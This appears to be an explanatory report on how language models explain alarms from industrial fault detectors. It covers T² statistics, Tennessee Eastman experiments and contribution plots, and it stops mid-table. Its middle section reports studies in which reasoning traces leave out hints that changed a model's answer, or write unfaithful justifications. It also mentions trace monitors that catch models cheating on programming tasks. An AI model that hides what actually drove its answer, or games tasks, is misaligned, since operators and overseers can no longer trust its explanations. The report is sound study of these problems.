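# What Language-Model Explanations Can and Cannot Show Operators of Industrial Monitoring Systems

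## How sensor monitoring works and where a language model enters

Industrial monitoring is the continuous measurement of a plant, such as a refinery, an oil well or a power station, so that people notice failures and upsets while they can still act on them. Sensors report temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions to a control room, where software compares the readings with what is normal. The simplest software checks each sensor against fixed limits. Many plants also run detectors, which are statistical or machine-learning programs that analyze many sensors together. A detector usually computes a number and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so an operator learns little more than that something is unusual.

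Engineers have recently tried to fill that gap with large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write fluently on almost any subject. A language model that puts the detector's output into words for the operator is called an explanation layer. Its prose is often clear, and it sometimes names the right cause. Whether it also gives the operator reason to trust the alarm is harder to judge and depends on what the detector is doing.

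### Alarms on single sensors

*Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, distinguishes process control, alarm and protection systems. Process control keeps the plant within its normal limits by adjusting valves automatically. Protection systems shut down, or "trip", equipment when it approaches a dangerous state. Alarms alert a person. As exida's *Alarm Management* explains, the industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 count a signal as an alarm only if it is audible or visible, is directed at the operator rather than an engineer or manager, indicates a problem rather than a normal condition, and requires a timely response.

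*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a simulated chemical plant with the usual arrangement of alarms and automatic shutdown. The protection system halts production if the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa or its temperature exceeds 175 °C. The alarm limits are set inside those values to warn the operator before a shutdown. An alarm sounds only after a reading has stayed beyond its alarm limit for a short time, and clears only when the reading has come some way back inside that limit. Otherwise, a reading hovering at the limit would continually switch the alarm on and off.

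Limits like these suit a variable with a known danger point, but they are a poor way to notice that a plant with dozens of sensors has begun to behave oddly. If each sensor's limits are set three standard deviations either side of its mean (the standard deviation measures how widely normal readings scatter), a normally distributed reading will fall outside them by chance 0.27% of the time. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the chance that at least one of p independent sensors falls outside its limits as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p. With 52 sensors that chance is 13%, so roughly one set of readings in eight would set off an alarm when nothing was wrong.

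Li, in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Chemical Processes Using Large Language Models*, defines detection as finding out whether a fault has occurred, and diagnosis as finding its root cause. Identification, the step between them, picks out the variables most relevant to the fault. A detector can raise a false alarm when there is no fault, or miss a fault by raising no alarm. Raising the detector's threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

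When a plant changes how it operates, a detector can both miss faults and raise false alarms. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* that a detector with a single definition of normal operation needs one broad enough to cover every legitimate condition the plant has been in. Moderate faults then fall within that definition, while a planned transition can still fall outside it and set off an alarm.

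### Detectors that read many sensors together

Sensor readings in a plant are rarely independent, and a detector can use the relationships between them. For example, the pressures in two connected vessels normally rise and fall together. Standardising each pressure, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes 0 the normal value and 1 one standard deviation above it. In this example, the correlation between the two pressures is 0.9, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

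In the reading (1.5, 1.5), both pressures are somewhat high, while in (1.5, −1.5) the first is somewhat high and the second somewhat low. Every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, so separate limits of three standard deviations on each sensor would pass both readings.

The T² statistic measures how far a whole reading lies from normal, given how the sensors usually move together. In general T² = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x, where x is the list of standardised values and Σ is the table of correlations between them. For two sensors with correlation ρ this multiplies out to

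T² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. For (1.5, 1.5), the numerator is 2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25 = 0.45, so T² is about 2.4. For (1.5, −1.5), the middle term changes sign, which makes the numerator 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55 and T² 45. If readings from normal operation follow a normal distribution with known mean and correlations, T² for two sensors follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99% of those readings have a T² below 9.21, the value listed in Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square*. With 9.21 as the alarm limit, (1.5, 1.5) raises no alarm, while (1.5, −1.5) raises one at almost five times the limit.

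The reading (1.5, −1.5) raises an alarm because its two values are much further apart than usual. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the standardised values has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and here the difference is 3, nearly seven times that. If the sensors were uncorrelated, both readings would score 4.5 and neither would raise an alarm.

An operator who checks the displays after this alarm sees two normal-looking pressures. The T² statistic helps little, because its value of 45 splits evenly between the sensors, 22.5 each. It would be the same whether one instrument had drifted or a blocked line had separated the vessels. Operators ask for a reason because the alarm is about the relationship between the two pressures, which no single display shows.

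The effect also appears in measured data. *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with 20 groups of four observations on two quality measurements, which have a correlation of about 0.92. Two groups lie outside the joint limit, although separate charts of the two measurements give no signal. JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, a teaching page from a maker of statistics software, has a similar example with a correlation of about 0.8 and adds that only the joint chart detects a change in the correlation itself.

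Monitoring systems with fifty sensors usually compress the data first. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal readings vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the variance. It projects each new reading onto these directions, divides each squared projection by that direction's normal variance, and adds up the results to get T². The threshold for T² allows a 1% chance of a false signal per reading. On a plant that reports every three minutes, that would mean about five false signals a day, so the system raises an alarm only after six exceedances in a row. Khan and colleagues calculate a false-alarm rate of 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, assuming that successive readings are independent. Readings three minutes apart on a real plant generally resemble one another, so the true rate is probably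 much higher. The rule also delays the alarm until at least 15 minutes after the first exceedance.

Compression can also hide faults. In the two-sensor example, 95% of the total variance lies in the direction where both sensors move together. A rule that keeps enough directions to cover 90% of the variance would keep only that one. The reading (1.5, −1.5) has no component in that direction, so it would score zero, and the most suspicious reading in the example would be a missed fault. Engineers can monitor the discarded directions with a separate statistic, but FaultExplainer's alarm uses only T².

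### The Tennessee Eastman Process

To count false alarms and missed faults, researchers need data showing when each fault began. Plants rarely have such data, so much of the research uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993, modelled on a real process at the Eastman company. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper. Reactants A, C, D and E form products G and H and a byproduct, F, while an inert component, B, passes through.

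The simulator has 41 measured variables and 12 manipulated ones. Of the measured variables, 22 are continuous readings such as reactor pressure or separator level. The other 19 are compositions from analysers, which produce a result every 6 to 15 minutes, with a delay of the same length. The manipulated variables are 11 valve positions and flows, which the control system adjusts, and the speed of the reactor's agitator. Many studies leave out the agitator speed and count 52 variables.

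The labelled faults are disturbances that a researcher can switch on at a chosen moment. The widely used dataset that Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe has 20 of them, each with 500 simulated runs of 48 hours. The fault starts eight hours into each run.

| Type of disturbance | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step change | 1–7 | Fault 6: loss of the A feed |
| Random variation | 8–12 | Fault 10: temperature of the C feed |
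| Slow drift | 13 | Reaction kinetics |
| Sticking valve | 14–15 | Fault 14: reactor cooling-water valve |
| Undisclosed | 16–20 | Cause never published |

Other versions of the simulator have 21 or 28 disturbances, so fault counts differ a little from study to study.

Some of these faults barely disturb the plant. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of the D feed, and Fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. Researchers widely regard all three as undetectable, and many studies leave them out, which makes their average results look better. The detector in FaultExplainer missed these three and Fault 4, out of 15 faults with known causes. The process is also a simulation. Ammar Khodja and colleagues list sensor noise, missing data and more complicated changes of operating condition among the things that make real plants harder to monitor.

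### Four places for a language model

A language model can enter this chain at four points. It can put the detector's decision into words, criticise that decision, combine several sources into a final diagnosis, or make the decision itself from the sensor data.

FaultExplainer uses a language model to put a detector's results into words. When the detector raises an alarm, the program selects the six variables that contributed most to T² (these contribution scores are a form of feature attribution). It sends the language model those variables, their deviations from normal and a description of the plant. In one test, Khan and colleagues switched on Fault 7, a pressure loss in the pipe that supplies component C. The flow of A and C fell by 8.90%, the control signal for that flow rose by 13.12%, and the pressures in three vessels dropped by 3 to 4%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, connected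 these changes correctly: less C was available, the control system called for more feed to compensate, the flow could not recover, and the pressures fell. This explanation is useful to an operator who would otherwise have to interpret six percentages. It also goes beyond wording the detector's result, because T² had shown only that the plant was abnormal. The language model inferred the pressure loss itself, with the help of a list of 15 possible causes.

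The division of labour is clearer when a separate diagnostic model names the fault. *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system for the same process in which neural networks do this. The language model first queries a single network. If that network's highest fault probability is below 95%, the language model must query a group of networks and report the alternatives, so the operator can see near ties that a display of only the top answer would hide. For one sample, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reported Fault 15 with a confidence of about 30%, followed by Fault 21 at 29.17% and Fault 9 at 11.84%, and advised the operator to check for symptoms of both 15 and 21.

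A language model needs its own evidence to criticize another model's label. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives a label from the models upstream, such as the unintended closure of a safety valve down the well, along with figures from four pressure and temperature sensors. For each sensor, the figures include the change since before the event, divided by the spread of its earlier readings. A result below 1 counts as small, below 3 as moderate, and anything more as large. The language model compares this pattern with a stored profile of each known type of event, then marks the label valid or invalid. It justifies the verdict from the sensor figures, so an engineer who sees "invalid" has a specific disagreement to investigate.

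A language model can also diagnose faults itself, either from sensor data alone or with the answer of a separate diagnostic model. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tests both arrangements. Seven language models diagnosed 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, choosing among normal operation and five faults. Given only a numerical summary of the 52 variables, they were right in 64.67% of cases on average, compared with about 17% for blind guessing. Kim then added one line with the answer of a fairly simple statistical classifier, which the language models could weigh against their own diagnosis. Their accuracy rose to 77.43%. The classifier alone scored 83.33%, so an operator would have been right more often using its answer directly than using the combined diagnosis.

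A language model working unaided did worse on oil wells. Lopes and colleagues tested one on nine types of event, and it ranked the correct type first in 35.1% of cases. They state that it is not a standalone classifier. The model received summary figures from four sensors, and some of the event types are symptoms that can have several causes, so the result reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the model's ability.

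The language model's place in the system matters for explanation because it determines which component's decision the text explains. When the language model words an alarm, the detector has made the decision, so a good explanation has to reflect what the detector computed. When the language model combines sources or decides alone, it makes the diagnosis itself, and describing the detector's calculations is no longer enough to explain the result. When it criticizes the detector's decision, the operator sees two decisions and has to choose between them. The language model's role may also change from one sentence to the next within a single product, as it does when FaultExplainer moves from the six deviations to a cause.

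Some researchers let the language model do more than advise. In the system that Alhazmi tested, the model is allowed to change the plant's setpoints, the target values for the automatic controls. Fixed rules and a forward simulation screen each proposed change before it takes effect.

### Products on sale in 2026

Vendors already sell combinations of these functions. On 2 September 2026, ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, announced what it calls an agentic troubleshooting system (press release on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). The company says the product has four AI agents. The first detects departures from normal across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms sound. The second uses engineering documents and operating procedures to advise on a remedy. The third logs operators' spoken or typed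 observations, and the fourth drafts the summary for the next shift.

The company also claims that its product is live at over 30 plants and can deliver value within 28 days. It promises earlier detection and fewer false positives, but the release includes no figures for false positives, missed faults or detection delay.

### Three questions about one alarm

An operator who receives an alarm and a paragraph of explanation can ask what result the detector gave, why it gave that result, and how often it is right. Fluent prose makes these questions easy to confuse. Another FaultExplainer case shows how they differ.

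Khan and colleagues switched on Fault 10, a random variation in the temperature of the C feed. The detector correctly classified the plant as abnormal because T² had stayed above its limit for six readings. Arithmetic on the sensor readings identified the six largest contributors to that decision, including the flow of A, up 43.63%, and the steam flow to the stripper, up 9.93%. o1-preview then gave an explanation of what had happened in the plant that was orderly and used the right numbers, but named the wrong cause. It attributed the deviations to a slow decline in the reaction, perhaps from a failing catalyst, and stated that this accounted for all six.

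An explanation of a single alarm, however good, cannot show how often the detector is right. Measuring that requires counting its results over many runs with known outcomes, including runs where it raised no alarm. This detector raised no alarm for Faults 3, 4, 9 and 15, so an explanation layer triggered only by alarms would have produced no text about them.

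## What a reasoning trace records

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a separate detector raised an alarm, the trace cannot be the reasoning behind it, because the detector had finished before the language model began. An operator may still mistake the trace for that reasoning, because it often reads like an engineer working through a problem.

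### Four texts about one alarm

In the earlier example of two connected vessels, standardised pressures of 1.5 and −1.5 gave a T² of 45 against an alarm limit of 9.21. If an explanation layer receives these figures, along with a note from the maintenance system that the second vessel's pressure transmitter is overdue for calibration, an operator could see four different texts about the same alarm.

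| Text | Where it comes from | Content in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's calculation | The detector | Pressures 1.5 and −1.5, usual correlation 0.9, T² 45, limit 9.21, alarm |
| Raw reasoning trace | The language model, before it answers | A blocked line or a drifting transmitter would both fit. The overdue calibration makes drift more likely. |
| Summary of the trace | A language model, from the trace | Compared the two pressures and identified transmitter drift. |
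| Post-hoc explanation | A language model, after the answer | The alarm sounded because the second vessel's transmitter has drifted. |

Only the detector's calculation raised the alarm, and it contains no calibration date or cause. The raw trace includes the blocked line as an alternative, which an operator would want to know. The summary omits both that alternative and the note that influenced the choice. The post-hoc explanation presents a guess about the cause as the reason for the alarm.

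Operators will rarely see a raw trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead. The oil-well system of Lopes and colleagues discards the raw trace and keeps only the final answer with its justification. Palod and colleagues found that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. In their study, GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations of R1's answers. An explanation from a different model can only be a plausible reconstruction of how the first one reached its answer.

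### Two links from the trace to the alarm

In the example, the detector's calculation determines whether the alarm sounds. The language model then receives a prompt and writes a trace and an answer. The trace can at best record how the model reached that answer. The model's only information about the detector's calculation is what the engineers put in the prompt.

The trace therefore explains the alarm only if it reflects what actually produced the language model's wording and that wording reflects what the detector computed.

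Either link can fail while the other holds. Suppose the calibration note did lead the language model to favour drift, as the trace records. The trace is then faithful to the language model's decision, but the explanation is wrong about the alarm. T² does not use calibration dates, so even reading the whole trace might not show an operator why the alarm sounded.

Suppose the explanation layer correctly writes that the alarm sounded because two pressures that normally move together had moved apart. The trace shows the language model calculating T² from the pressures, but the model had copied the value, 45, from its prompt. The trace is wrong about what the model did, even though the operator still has a correct explanation of the alarm.

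For someone who wants to understand an alarm, the link to the detector matters more, and an engineer can check it without a trace by comparing the explanation's wording with the detector's numbers. This is easy for T² and much harder for a large neural network. The trace becomes important when the language model has made its own judgement, such as choosing drift over a blocked line. Most research on whether traces are faithful to such judgements has used exam questions rather than plant data.

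### What traces leave out

In the usual test of whether a trace is complete, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. They placed example questions before the real one and put the correct answer in the same position in every example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position in the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong option and no mention of the pattern.

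In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main results. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

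In a control room, a maintenance note or a label from an upstream classifier would play the role of a hint. Such lines do change answers, as the classifier's line did in Kim's experiment. If language models' traces in a control room resembled those in the hint experiments, some would justify the diagnosis from sensor readings without mentioning the line that decided it.

Young's own experiment is much larger, and its results vary more. He tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Among those runs, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three automatic ways of classifying the same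 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts that followed them. This measure is crude because it can also count a trace that merely repeats the hint, but the wide gap still suggests that an operator who sees only the final answer would miss much of what the trace contained.

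Planted hints are artificial, and models show lower rates of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models in separate prompts whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in some production models, but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, since a trace can omit an influence without producing contradictory answers.

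### Does an incomplete trace still explain?

In 2025, Barez and colleagues generalized from such results, arguing that a trace explains an answer only if its steps affect the answer, the answer really depends on them, the trace includes every important cause and the reasoning is sound. In one of their examples of a trace that falls short, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without noting the change. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup, but describes the school method of carrying the one.

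They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. By this count, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces reflect a model's actual computation. They want researchers to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but to stop treating a trace as sufficient evidence without further checks.

A model can answer most problems correctly while producing only invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics problems paired with worked solutions to unrelated problems. They solved 82% of problems similar to their training data without producing a single valid trace. Models trained on correct solutions did much better, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace. An operator therefore cannot infer from a correct diagnosis that the trace is sound,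 especially on an unfamiliar problem, although a model that produces an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with false ones. A trace compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, but what remains may still be true. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that when a hint had changed the answer, at least 80% of traces did not mention it. They then replaced the traces that had failed this test with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the model had been relying on the trace even though the trace did not mention the hint.

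They also sampled many traces for the same question. When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4b, a small model, and below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints given through formatting or metadata.

The objection is right about what the hint test measures, but it helps an operator less than one might expect from the 90% figure, because an operator normally reads one trace, not 16. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%.

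### When the model needs the steps

On a hard problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps, and the trace is then part of the computation. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces become informative in such cases, and in their experiments, monitors that read the traces caught almost everything they were meant to detect. Other researchers have found that reading traces reliably catches models cheating on programming tasks. On an easy question, however, a model can settle on an answer at once and write the steps afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent work on "performative" traces, which continue long after the model has settled on its answer.

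Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this argument on a task that resembles fault diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records with 22 attributes, including laboratory values, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of being right if it had to answer immediately, so it could not have settled on the answer first and justified it later.

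They then removed one attribute at a time and sampled large numbers of new traces. If a model is right with probability p₁ when the record includes an attribute and p₀ when it does not, then at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of its correct answers with the attribute depended on it. With 50% and 40%, for example, the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, the average was at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never used either one in their reasoning, although many began by restating the whole record.

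In a further test, Bürger and colleagues added the missing attribute only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This had 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so both attributes had acted mainly through the written steps, which did not name them. Zaman and Srivastava found something similar with hints and count it in favour of traces. That holds for a researcher who can edit a trace and rerun the model, but an operator can only read the trace, which does not mention the influence.

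The models in these experiments had at most 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a trace becomes reliable about a factor once the model needs to spend many consecutive steps on that factor. If they are right, a trace would be a better guide to a long comparison of candidate faults than to a single line in the prompt that changes the model's choice. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve, partly because better models can do more without written steps.

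A trace may also contain a warning that the model ignores in its answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave models four conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, one with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified this flaw every time it reviewed that claim alone. When given all four estimates, it questioned the figure in 29.4% of its traces, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway. The raw trace is valuable here because an operator who received only the answer would not see the doubt.

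Engineers can find out what influenced a language model without relying on the trace, by changing the suspected cause and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function with the misleading parameter names "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. For the two vessels, an engineer could delete the calibration note and rerun the explanation layer 30 times. If the diagnosis of drift disappeared, the note had caused it, whether or not the trace mentioned it. A full investigation of one behaviour cost the researchers one or two dollars. The method tests only the language model, so it cannot show why the detector raised the alarm.

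### When the language model is the detector

If a language model reads the sensor data and decides whether to raise an alarm, there is no separate detector for it to misdescribe, so the only link left to check is the one between its text and its own decision. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, a 2025 study from Hitachi America, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues tested this arrangement on a simulated heating and cooling system with nine sensors and three possible faults: a refrigerant leak, a failing compressor and a blocked filter.

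The data were hourly readings over ten days. Each hour, the language model received a window of recent readings and had to decide whether the latest hour was abnormal. The prompt asked for key observations, then a yes or no, then an explanation of any anomaly. The observations may have shaped the model's decision, but it wrote the explanation after deciding.

Lee and colleagues compared prompts containing raw readings, descriptive statistics such as each sensor's mean, range and trend, or both. Adding reference data from normal operation to some prompts made no consistent difference. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of abnormal hours that raised an alarm. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

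| Anomaly detection, 36-hour window | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistical rules | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GPT-4.1-nano had an F1 between 0.79 and 0.81 with raw readings alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models work best with statistics and can come close to the simple rules.

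The figures can also be read much less favourably. When recall is almost 1, nearly every mistake is a false alarm, so an accuracy of 0.73 means that about 27% of all hours had a false alarm. Precision was also 0.73, so 27% of the alarms were false, which is possible only if almost every hour had an alarm. A program that raised an alarm every hour without reading any sensor would get an F1 of about 0.84 on the same data. The language models and the simple rules therefore hardly distinguished normal hours from abnormal ones. The highest precision, 0.75, came from a setup with raw readings that had one of the lowest F1 scores.

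The explanations give no sign of this. In one false alarm, GPT-4.1-nano reported a spike in airflow to 1,000, along with high compressor power and cooling output, and suggested a faulty sensor or an operational fault. The readings were real, but Lee and colleagues note that an expert would expect such airflow when cooling demand is high. None of the three simulated faults raises airflow. The explanation also described the reading of 1,000 as "well above" the previous maximum, which it gave as 1,000.

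An explanation of a correct alarm had a similar flaw. It cited a rise in outdoor temperature as part of the evidence, although the simulator's outdoor temperature follows a daily cycle that no fault can affect. Such explanations can still help the engineers who build these systems, because they show that the model tends to treat any extreme value as a fault.

Naming the fault was harder. The prompts described the typical signs of each fault, and GPT-4o had the highest F1, 0.59, with a separate prompt for each of the three faults. With this setup it found about 94% of the faults that were present, but fewer than half of the faults it named were real. With a single prompt for all three, its F1 was 0.58 at best. GPT-4.1-nano did worse with either setup. The simple rules never identified a fault correctly, but they had the highest accuracy, 0.71, because most of the correct answers were "not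 present".

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models improved with feedback. In a second, 20-day simulation, a filter repeatedly became blocked, and after each cycle the next prompt included the model's earlier predictions and the correct answers. Accuracy fell in the early cycles for most setups and stayed low. It was close to zero during a long period without faults, so the models were still reporting faults almost every hour despite the corrections. The exception was GPT-4o with raw readings, which recovered to 100% accuracy in the quiet period but then missed the final fault. Overall, the rate of alarms did not follow the rate of faults, which is all that calibration can mean here because the models gave yes-or-no answers without probabilities.

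GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1-nano from 2025, and neither was trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Newer models may well do better, but their explanations would not replace counting false alarms.

### Turning signals into words first

*S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026), short for "signals to semantics" fault diagnosis, gives the language model more help with the numbers. The method first selects a set of typical patterns from 500 samples of normal operation. For each new reading, it finds the closest combination of these patterns and subtracts it to get the deviation from normal. It then picks out the sensors that deviate most or earliest.

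A language model describes each selected sensor's behaviour in at most 100 words, under instructions not to speculate about causes. In a separate step, it compares the descriptions with records of known faults and either names a fault or asks for data from another sensor. It does this five times, and the most frequent answer becomes the diagnosis.

Li and Zhao tested the method on 13 cases from a facility at Cranfield University that pumps water, oil and air through a pressurised system. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, named the right fault in 10 cases (77%). The other models that write a reasoning trace were right in 7 or 8 cases, and the models that do not write one were right in 3 or 4. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is wide, from about 50% to 92%.

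One case shows how a trace can help. When the water line was blocked, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning trace, diagnosed a blocked air line and wrote that the air pressure fitted this. But the air pressure was falling, and a blocked air line would have raised it, so an operator could have refuted the explanation by checking the trend display. The model's only three correct diagnoses in the whole test were of blocked air lines, so it may simply have favoured that answer.

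DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed the same case correctly. According to the text it produced, the water flow had dropped to zero while the valve was opening further, and the air line could not be blocked because the air flow was above normal. An operator can check these statements against the sensor readings, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

In S2S-FDD, however, a separate monitoring system detects the faults and supplies their start and end times, so the test contains no false alarms for the language model to reject and no missed faults for it to find. The model can explain in its text why it named a blocked water line, but an operator would have to look at the monitoring system to learn why the alarm sounded.

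## From an alarm to a named cause

After a T² alarm, the monitoring system shows the engineer one number computed from all the sensors. Engineers usually divide this number into a contribution from each sensor and look first at the sensors with the largest contributions. A bar chart of the contributions is called a contribution plot. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) describes these plots as by far the most popular way to look for the cause of such an alarm, partly because they need no records of past faults. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) still divides T² in this way, and flags a component as responsible when its contribution exceeds its own limit.

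### Dividing T² among the sensors

If ωⱼₖ is the entry of Σ⁻¹ for sensors j and k, T² is the sum of xⱼxₖωⱼₖ over all combinations of j and k. The contribution of sensor j is

cⱼ = xⱼ (ωⱼ₁x₁ + ωⱼ₂x₂ + … + ωⱼₚxₚ).

In the example of the two connected vessels, with standardised pressures of 1.5 and −1.5, the bracket is 15 for the first sensor and −15 for the second. Multiplying each value by its sensor's reading gives the even split of 22.5 per sensor.

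The formula splits every product of two readings equally between the two sensors. That may look arbitrary, but it agrees with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the sensors and the payoff is T². For sensor j the rule is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other sensors, |S| is the size of the group and p is the number of sensors. The payoff v(S) is the T² that results from using the real readings of the sensors in S and the mean for all the others.

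T² is 0 when both sensors are set to their means. Replacing either mean with the sensor's real reading raises T² to 11.8, and replacing both raises it to 45. Each sensor therefore adds 11.8 if its reading is entered first and 33.2 if it is entered second, an average of 22.5.

With 52 sensors, the sum has about two quadrillion terms for each sensor. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) prove in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* that for T² the sum reduces to the short formula for cⱼ. For other detectors, engineers can use SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to calculate such scores for any machine-learning model. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) applies SHAP to the Tennessee Eastman Process.

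The result depends on what value replaces a missing sensor's reading. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the mean, while other researchers often use the value expected given the remaining sensors. Suppose the reading is (0, −3), which has a T² of 47.4. With the mean as the substitute, the first sensor receives 0 and the second 47.4. With the expected value, they receive 19.2 and 28.2. Both pairs sum to 47.4, so a percentage such as "sensor 2 accounts for 59% of the alarm" means little unless the substitute is also reported. Mishra (2026) notes that root-cause methods often adapt feature attributions that assume the features are independent, which sensors in a plant rarely are.

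### When one transmitter drifts

If both vessels are really at 1.5 and the second transmitter has drifted by −3, the first sensor receives half of the alarm score even though it is healthy.

If both vessels had been at −1.5 and the first transmitter had drifted by +3, the reading would also have been (1.5, −1.5). The two starting points are equally common in normal operation, so no calculation that uses only this reading and the usual correlation can identify which transmitter failed.

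Sometimes the wrong sensor gets the higher score. If the vessels are really at 2 and the second transmitter drifts by −3, the reading is (2, −1). The healthy sensor then gets a contribution of 30.5 and the failed one 14.7.

Westerhuis and colleagues were the first to describe how a faulty sensor changes the contributions of healthy ones, a problem engineers call smearing. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues showed that it affects three common ways of calculating contributions. The first, partial decomposition, is the formula for cⱼ above. The second, complete decomposition, multiplies the reading by the square root of the matrix Σ⁻¹ and squares each entry of the result. The third, the reconstruction-based contribution, is the amount by which T² falls when the calculation replaces one sensor's reading with the value that best fits the others.

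In each row of the following table, the second transmitter has drifted by −3. The cells give the healthy sensor's contribution, then the failed sensor's.

| True pressures | Reading | Partial | Complete | Reconstruction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0, −3) | 0 / 47.4 | 13.4 / 34.0 | 38.4 / 47.4 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | (1.5, −1.5) | 22.5 / 22.5 | 22.5 / 22.5 | 42.8 / 42.8 |
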